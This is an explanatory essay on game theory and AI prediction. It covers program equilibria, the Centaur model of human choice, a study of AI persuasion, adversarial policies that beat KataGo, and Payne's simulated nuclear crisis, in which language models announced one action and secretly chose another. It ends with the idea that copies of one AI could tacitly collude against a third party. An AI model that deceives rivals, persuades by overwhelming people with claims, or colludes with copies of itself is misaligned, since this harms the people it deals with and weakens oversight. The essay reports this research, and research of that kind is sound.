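The last result can change if higher types recognize lower ones. Suppose a type-1 player expects a random claim and asks for $96, which is one of the best replies. A higher type predicts this and claims $95, so it receives $97 and type 1 receives $93. But in Mohlin's model, two players of the same type recognize each other and play the equilibrium, which earns them only $2 each. In a population made up entirely of the highest type, a type-1 newcomer would therefore average $93 while everyone else averaged about $2. Type 1 would spread, even though it earns less than the higher type whenever the two meet.

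This example assumes that equals can't agree on anything better than $2. In *Evolution of theories of mind*, Mohlin (2012) again found that lower types survive alongside higher ones under plausible conditions, in a model where each type expects everyone else to be exactly one level below it. Mohlin leaves out the extra resources a larger brain needs, and including them would favour the lower types further.

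### Why new games favour knowing what others want

*The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2016) reaches the opposite conclusion from Stahl. In its model, players keep meeting games they have never seen, so they can't be born with the right answer.

Suppose Ann chooses one of two boxes, and then Ben picks an item from it for them to share. The left box contains cake, which is worth 10 to Ann, and liver, which is worth 0. The right box contains bread, worth 6, and soup, worth 5. If Ann knows nothing about Ben, the right box is slightly better, with an average of 5.5 against 5. If she has seen him choose cake over liver before, she should take the left box and get 10, even if these two boxes are new to her.

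Robalino and Robson compare naive and sophisticated players in a setting where new items appear from time to time. Naive players treat every combination of items as a separate game. They may be very clever about games they have already played, but in a new one they consider only their own payoffs. Sophisticated players observe which items others choose and work out what they prefer.

With 100 items, there are 4,950 pairs to compare but 100 million ways to fill the four places in the two boxes, counting those in which an item appears more than once. Adding one item creates 100 new pairs and about 4 million new games. If people play 10,000 games before the next item is added, a sophisticated player has time to learn nearly all of Ben's new preferences, while a naive player will have seen only a tiny fraction of the new games.

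Let the number of games played before the next item arrives be *m*^α, where *m* is the number of items so far. In games like Ann and Ben's, the sophisticated players who make the best use of what they have learnt take over the population when α is between 1 and 3. New items arrive too fast for anyone to learn about them if α is below 1, and so slowly that naive players have already seen most games if it is above 3. The range stays the same in longer games, although naive players who move early have even more games to learn. A game with three moves and two options at each has eight places to fill, so 100 items make 10^16 possible games, but there are still only 4,950 pairs of items for each player whose preferences matter.

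The sophisticated players win even if their way of thinking puts them at a small disadvantage in every game. This answers Stahl, whose dumb players survived because the right strategy never changed. In new games, the right choice depends on preferences that no fixed rule could have taken into account. Qi and Vul, in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, similarly argue that the interactions game theorists usually study are too simple to require a theory of mind.

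This is probably the best formal case that modelling other minds keeps its value, but it supports broad knowledge more than deep reasoning. Ann gains by knowing what many people want in many situations. She needs to think about what Ben knows only if someone else moves after him, so the number of moves in the game limits how deeply she must reason. Once she knows all the relevant preferences, she makes the best choice almost every time and has nothing more to gain.

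The model also leaves out deception. Each player meets random members of a large population, so no individual can mislead the others by acting against their own preferences. Robalino and Robson point out that a player who met the same opponents repeatedly might want to mislead them this way. Poker players and rival governments do try to mislead their opponents, and Ann might learn much more slowly if Ben were trying to hide what he liked.

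There is some evidence that people learn this way. Erik Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson ran experiments on a two-move version of the game and found that people became significantly better at using an opponent's preferences to predict their moves, but did not learn complete games one by one.

### When foresight hurts the predictor

In the traveller's dilemma, two players of the highest type did badly because both understood the situation so well. A player can also do badly by being the only one who can predict the other. In Chicken, Ann and Bob drive towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Ann's payoff comes first.

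| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Ann goes straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Ann can foresee Bob's choice, and Bob knows it. If he goes straight, she will swerve, because swerving gets her 2 and going straight would get her 1. If he swerves, she will go straight. Bob therefore gets 4 by going straight and 2 by swerving, so he goes straight. Ann gets only 2, even though she predicted him perfectly. The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience.

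If neither could predict the other, one equilibrium would be for each to swerve half the time, which gives both an average of 2.5. Ann's foresight therefore leaves her half a point worse off than at that equilibrium. If Bob didn't know about her foresight, he would still swerve half the time. She would get 4 when he swerved and 2 when he didn't, an average of 3, which is half a point better than at the equilibrium.

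Bob needs no special intelligence to benefit from this. He only has to know that Ann will see what he does and respond sensibly. She could do better by convincing him that she won't respond. If he saw her lock her steering wheel in place before he chose, he would swerve and she would get 4. If they play repeatedly, she might also go straight even though she foresees that he will too. She would get 1 instead of 2 in that round, but if it persuades him to swerve from then on, she gains two points in every later round.

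For someone making a decision alone, free information can't make the average result worse, because they can always ignore it. The same is true of secret information in a game, since the other players don't react to it. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is true even if both players know who has the information, because that player can still ignore it and use an equilibrium strategy. If Ann could foresee Bob's choices in matching pennies, she would win every round, even if Bob knew she could. Information can hurt a player only if others change their behaviour because the player has it, and the player can't convince them that it won't be used.

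This also happens in trade, as George Akerlof showed in 1970 with the market for used cars. Suppose a car is worth between $0 and $10,000 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. If neither knows the exact value, they can agree on a price of $6,000, because the car is worth on average $5,000 to the owner and $7,500 to the buyer.

If the owner learns the exact value, and the buyer knows that she has, she will sell at $6,000 only if the car is worth less than that to her. Such cars are worth an average of $3,000 to her and $4,500 to him, so he would lose $1,500 on average. A lower price doesn't help, because the cars she would sell at that price would still be worth an average of only three quarters of it to him. They can't trade, and the owner misses out on the $1,000 she would have gained on average if she had known less. Few people may likewise be willing to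 bet or trade with an agent known for predicting better than everyone else.

### Programs that read each other

Being predictable can also help both sides. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two ordinary players who meet once should both defect.

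But suppose both submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects and gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs, which makes this a program equilibrium. The programs compare texts instead of running each other, so they also avoid the problem Lewis and Richardson described, in which each side waits for the other to finish its calculation.

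The same method can solve the earlier problems. In Chicken, Ann and Bob could submit programs that swerve if the texts match and go straight otherwise. Both would get 3, and anyone who submitted a different program could get at most 2. In the traveller's dilemma, both travellers could submit programs that claim $100 if the texts match and $2 otherwise.

Tennenholtz proved that, in general, programs of this kind can support any achievable result that gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold them down to. This makes cooperation possible but doesn't settle its terms. In the prisoner's dilemma, one program could cooperate every time while the other defected half the time, so the players would average payoffs of 1.5 and 4, respectively. The first player would still get more than the 1 from mutual defection, so this unequal arrangement can be an equilibrium. Mutual defection also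 remains an equilibrium.

Comparing texts is fragile, because a single extra space would make two otherwise identical programs defect. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its response. If both players use it, each program may run a copy of the other, which may run a copy of the first, and so on. But each copy has a 5% chance of cooperating without running another, so the chain ends after an average of 20 programs, and every program in it copies that cooperation. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program defects 95% of the time, so the defector's average payoff is only 1.2.

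None of these programs is very intelligent, and a weak agent could use one when dealing with a much stronger agent. But it is hard to be sure that the text a player shows is the program it will actually run, and a stronger agent may be better at faking this. In a two-player zero-sum game, players have nothing to agree on even if they can reliably read each other's programs, and an evader has every reason to hide its program.

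## Does modelling people and other AI systems give an AI an open-ended advantage?

In the games discussed so far, a predictor could gain a great deal from a careless opponent but very little from one who played soundly. AI systems now interact with huge numbers of people, few of whom try to make themselves hard to predict, and AI systems increasingly interact with one another. If better prediction brings an ever-growing advantage, it should start to appear in these interactions.

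### How well can AI predict what people will choose?

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict people's choices in almost any psychology experiment that can be described in words. They collected more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the experiment's instructions and the person's earlier choices, and named the result Centaur.

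They tested Centaur on participants whose records they had kept out of the training data. Models scored higher the more probability they gave to the choice each person actually made. The published averages convert to a typical probability of 64% for Centaur, 57% for specialized models that psychologists had written for particular experiments, and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur did better than the specialized models in all but one experiment.

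More capable models may help most in unfamiliar situations. A smaller version of Centaur, with about a ninth as many parameters, predicted people well in experiments like those in its training data but was less reliable in new ones. In familiar situations, a simple rule can predict people as well as a more capable model. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing four expert ratings of each. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and a simpler model got wrong, then used them to improve the simpler model. The final version was a weighted average of two rules of thumb, and it fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

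Critics have mostly attacked the claim that Centaur explains how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. This criticism hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict people, but others matter more. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that simple changes to an experiment make the model behave in wildly implausible ways, and Science (2025) reports complaints that it remembers too many digits and reacts faster than any person could. A later study from Zhejiang University, described in Neuroscience News, also raised doubts about the model, and Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* presents it as evidence that Centaur was just very good at memorizing patterns.

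A memorized pattern is still useful as long as people stick to it. But the participants had no reason to avoid being predictable to Centaur, and someone who knew about the model could have changed their habits. We can therefore infer little from these results about how well Centaur would predict a person trying to evade it.

### How much of people's behaviour is predictable?

Centaur's score of 64% might be close to the best possible or far below it, depending on how much of people's behaviour follows a pattern at all. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, suggested a way to find out. They defined a theory's completeness as

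(error of a naive guess − error of the theory) / (error of a naive guess − smallest achievable error)

A theory that does no better than the naive guess scores 0%, and one that captures everything predictable scores 100%. The smallest achievable error was estimated from a table of what people usually did in each situation in a large dataset. With enough data, no theory that uses the same information can predict better than the table.

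| What the theory has to predict | Naive guess | Best theory tested | Table | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sure payment a person would accept instead of a lottery ticket (squared error) | 103.8 | 67.4 | 65.6 | 95% |
| A person's first move in an unfamiliar game with three options (share wrong) | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| The last of eight coin tosses that a person makes up (squared error) | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

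In the first row, no theory could predict much better than the existing one, whose errors are large because people value the same ticket differently. In the second, the best possible prediction is still wrong 41% of the time. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that several papers have found economic models to be nearly complete on their own data, despite falling well short of perfect accuracy.

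The made-up coin tosses are the closest of the three to matching pennies. Existing theories miss most of the pattern in them, so a better predictor could improve on those theories several times over, but the pattern is weak. The table reduces the squared error from 0.25 to 0.2441, so its predicted probabilities typically differ from one half by about 0.077 (the square root of 0.0059). A matcher who used the table would be right at most about 58% of the time and win at most about 0.15 coins a round, compared with at most about 0.06 using the best existing theory. A larger table might do slightly better, but the limit can't be much higher for a predictor that sees only the previous seven tosses.

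A predictor that knows more about a person has a higher limit on its accuracy. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by how they had valued a few lottery tickets, the table's squared error for the remaining tickets fell from 65.6 to 55.5. An AI that had read years of someone's messages might do much better. More information can therefore keep improving predictions after more intelligence has stopped helping, though it isn't known how far.

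### Persuading people

An AI that understands people well might also be better at changing their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people's ratings, compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

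| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to the debaters' speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

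In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The result is only weak evidence against that prediction, because giving away a few pence is a very small sacrifice.

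The AI seems to have won by writing more and faster, rather than by understanding its listeners better. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Once the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across people and AI, the average number of claims accounted for most of the differences in persuasion, and it mattered more than whether the claims were accurate.

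The shift in opinion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each extra claim added less. Going from 12 claims to 37 increased the shift by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. Another 2.6 points would take about 74 claims in a conversation of about the same length. People can read only so fast, so this method of persuasion probably has a practical limit not far above the AI's results.

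The study can't show whether persuasion levels off as AI becomes more intelligent. It used six models but wasn't designed to compare more and less capable ones. The models were also told to persuade by providing information, so the study didn't test an AI that studied each listener and adapted to them. A better test would compare models of different ability that respond at the same speed and length.

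The human results show that an apparent plateau can be misleading. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the ability of each of 318 human persuaders, and the highest estimate was 9.9 points. The AI reached about 13, though someone who had studied only people might have concluded that nobody could do much better than 10.

Most of the effect also wore off. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the average shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 for the human persuaders. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Repeated conversations might maintain or increase the effect, but nobody has tested this.

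Rivals can respond too. If one political campaign gains votes by using AI, its opponents can use the same AI, which may cancel out much of the advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models could still benefit, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

### What changes when the target is an AI?

An AI can be much easier to study than a person. People remember earlier questions and may become suspicious, whereas anyone with a copy of a language model can restart it from the same state as often as they like. Li and Huang's poker program could need about 1,000 observations to confirm one of an opponent's mistakes. Collecting them could take months against a human player, but might take minutes with a copy of an AI player. If a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, anyone can calculate the exact probability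 it gives to each possible next word instead of estimating it.

Other features make an AI harder to predict. Developers often replace their models, and what a rival has learnt about one version may not apply to the next. An AI can also act before a slow predictor finishes calculating. And it can use a true random number generator, so that even a rival with a perfect copy of the AI couldn't predict the results.

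Skill at predicting people may not transfer to AI systems either. In one of Binz and colleagues' tests, Centaur predicted people's responses in four economic games with 64% accuracy, but was only 35% accurate for an artificial agent with matching overall statistics. Binz and colleagues regard this as a success because they want Centaur to resemble people, who also struggled to predict the artificial agent. A system trained to predict machines might have done much better.

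### How a weak program beat a superhuman one at Go

The best-known example of one AI exploiting another comes from the board game Go, where programs have been stronger than any person for about a decade. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) shows how exploitable such a program can be. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, a leading program, by training a second program, the adversary, to play repeatedly against a fixed copy of it. The adversary could also consult that copy to see how KataGo would reply.

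The adversary learnt to win by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the threat until it is too late to save the ring. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. Otherwise, the adversary played badly enough for amateurs to beat it.

Searching more positions didn't solve KataGo's problem, as the adversary could still win when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, also learnt to use the trick without a computer's help and beat several other superhuman programs with it, which showed that they shared the weakness the adversary had found.

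This shows that a very strong player can still be highly exploitable. KataGo had become superhuman mostly by playing against itself, which gave it little practice against this trick. The adversary didn't have to be more intelligent than KataGo to exploit it, but it did need an unchanging copy of KataGo to practise against. If weak agents can do this to strong ones, the ability to exploit an opponent may depend as much on access to that opponent as on intelligence.

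KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers retrained an existing adversary against the December 2023 version of KataGo, and it won 65% of games. The developers then added positions from the new attack too. In the same study, another retrained adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was examining 65,536 positions per move.

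By mid-2024 the defence had made the attack less reliable but hadn't stopped it. The new adversaries used the same trick with differently shaped groups inside the ring. A human player would easily have dealt with all of these shapes, so KataGo seems to have learnt to recognize particular examples rather than the pattern they share.

This contest resembles the one between Legg's predictors and evaders, in which each side can defeat a fixed version of the other. The attacker's reward doesn't grow from one round to the next, since a game of Go is worth only one win. The attacker also has to retrain after every KataGo update. If KataGo changed faster than anyone could retrain an adversary, most of the advantage would disappear.

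### Can language models predict themselves and each other?

An AI may have an advantage in predicting systems like itself. Researchers test this by asking a model what it would do and then checking what it does. In one of the tasks in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a model has to name the first, second or third word of the answer it would give to a question. In another, it has to predict what it would conclude about an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step, without actually doing that reasoning.

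*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier results on how well models predict their own behaviour. Several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were fairly good at predicting their own answers, but when two rules suited a situation equally well, they did only slightly better than chance at predicting which one they would follow. In another study, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour and trained other models to predict that same behaviour. The models that predicted themselves did better, which Binder and colleagues took as evidence that a model has access to information about itself that outsiders lack.

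The result may have a simpler explanation. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model might predict itself better just because the other models are different from it. Suppose two models each give the same answer whenever a question is repeated, agree with each other on 70% of questions, and predict any model's answer by working out their own. Each will be right every time about itself and 70% of the time about the other, without any special access to its own workings. Other researchers have found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, with no extra benefit when the two are identical. The dispute continues, and *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) lists recent findings on both sides.

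If prediction depends mainly on similarity, a model might predict a close relative better than a much more intelligent but unrelated system could. That would help a company predict how its own models would behave. It would be less useful in a contest between the two relatives, because each could predict the other equally well.

### Forecasting a rival in a simulated crisis

Predicting a rival is harder than predicting answers to a list of questions, because the rival may change its behaviour during the game. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, two at a time. On each turn, both models predicted the other's next action and announced an intended action. Each then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Payne ranked the possible actions on a scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war (1,000),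 but the models saw only descriptions of the actions, not their numbers.

Nine of the 21 games had no announced deadline. The table leaves out games in which a model played against a copy of itself.

| Model | Average forecasting error without a deadline | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
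| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Accurate forecasts help a player little if it responds to them badly. In games without a deadline, the best forecaster won every time, but GPT-5.2 lost every time despite forecasting almost as accurately. It tended to underestimate how aggressive its rivals would be, and it kept responding with restraint while they escalated.

With a deadline, GPT-5.2 behaved very differently. In one game against Gemini, it was restrained for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear attack just before time ran out. A random accident, which Payne had built into the game, turned this into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not carrying out its threats. In another game, Gemini noted that its rival's false alarms might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat.

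The models had learnt GPT-5.2's habits accurately, but their forecasts failed because they relied on those habits when the deadline gave GPT-5.2 a reason to act differently. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 was exploiting its reputation, but the forecasts would have been just as wrong if it had been restrained for 18 turns and then panicked. Claude influenced its rivals' expectations more consistently. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low. Once a crisis had turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced, and its rivals didn't learn to allow for this.

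There are too few games here to rank the models confidently. As Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain all of the change. Developers have since released much more capable models, which might be better at foreseeing a sudden change but also at concealing one, so we can't assume that forecasts would be more accurate if both sides were more capable.

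### Agents that treat themselves as part of the world

Each of Payne's models had to predict a rival that was also predicting it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical theory of agents in this position. Most theories of learning, including the one behind AIXI, treat the agent as separate from the world it predicts. This is a problem when the world contains other agents, because their actions depend partly on what they expect the agent to do.

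Meulemans and colleagues' agents avoid this by predicting their own actions as well as the rest of the world. Such an agent works much like AIXI, favouring simple programs that fit its experience. But each program describes a whole universe, including the agent's own actions, so the agent gives more weight to programs that correctly predicted both what it saw and what it did.

This makes the agent's own behaviour count as evidence about the world. If it finds itself cooperating, it gives more weight to universes in which agents like it cooperate, so it expects similar agents to cooperate too.

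This can change what the agent does in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, a player gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability *s* that the other player will make the same choice. It then expects 3*s* from cooperating and *s* + 5(1 − *s*), or 5 − 4*s*, from defecting. Cooperating is better if *s* is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. For two copies of the same program, *s* would be well above this, so both would cooperate and get 3. Unlike the players in a program equilibrium, they don't have to read each other's code.

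Many philosophers and game theorists reject this reasoning, arguing that the agent's choice doesn't cause the other player's choice and that defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that gives the best evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes. The two theories agree in matching pennies against an unrelated opponent, so the dispute is mainly about how agents should treat others that resemble them.

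The theory also gives the agent a reason to expect such resemblance. A program for a universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit agent needs to describe that agent only once and add an instruction to run it twice, whereas a program for two unrelated agents of that size needs about 2,000 bits. Each extra bit halves a universe's weight, so the universe with two copies gets far more weight than any particular universe with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent which favours simple universes in this way always expects some similarity between itself and its surroundings.

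Payne found that models sometimes wrongly assumed that their rivals reasoned as they did. GPT-5.2, which usually did what it announced, decided that Claude went beyond its own announcements because Claude was bad at judging or controlling its behaviour. GPT-5.2 didn't consider that Claude might be doing this on purpose, and it lost the game. A real agent has to learn how its rivals differ from it, which may be difficult if a rival is trying to appear similar.

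In the theory, the agents eventually predict one another correctly. This requires the true universe to be on each agent's list, which is called having a grain of truth. AIXI doesn't meet this condition when it faces another AIXI, because its list contains only computable environments and AIXI isn't computable. Meulemans and colleagues therefore use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult it. If a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle can answer at random.

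Lewis and Richardson described a problem in which two predictors each wait for the other to finish. Agents can avoid this problem by answering at random. In matching pennies, each agent can predict without contradiction that the other will show heads half the time, and both will be right. Meulemans and colleagues describe their idealized agents as having an infinite order of theory of mind. If two of these agents play matching pennies this way, each understands the other's strategy completely but still breaks even on average.

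No computer could run these agents exactly, but Meulemans and colleagues suggest that they are a useful model of current AI systems, which learn to predict their own actions along with everything else in their data. If so, the most valuable result of mutual prediction may be coordination between similar systems. In the three-player game of heads and tails, two players could profit at the third's expense by secretly agreeing to match each other. Two copies of the same AI might manage this without an agreement, by making the same choice from the same information. The third player might lose even if he were more intelligent than either of them, unless he could get his own copy of the AI.
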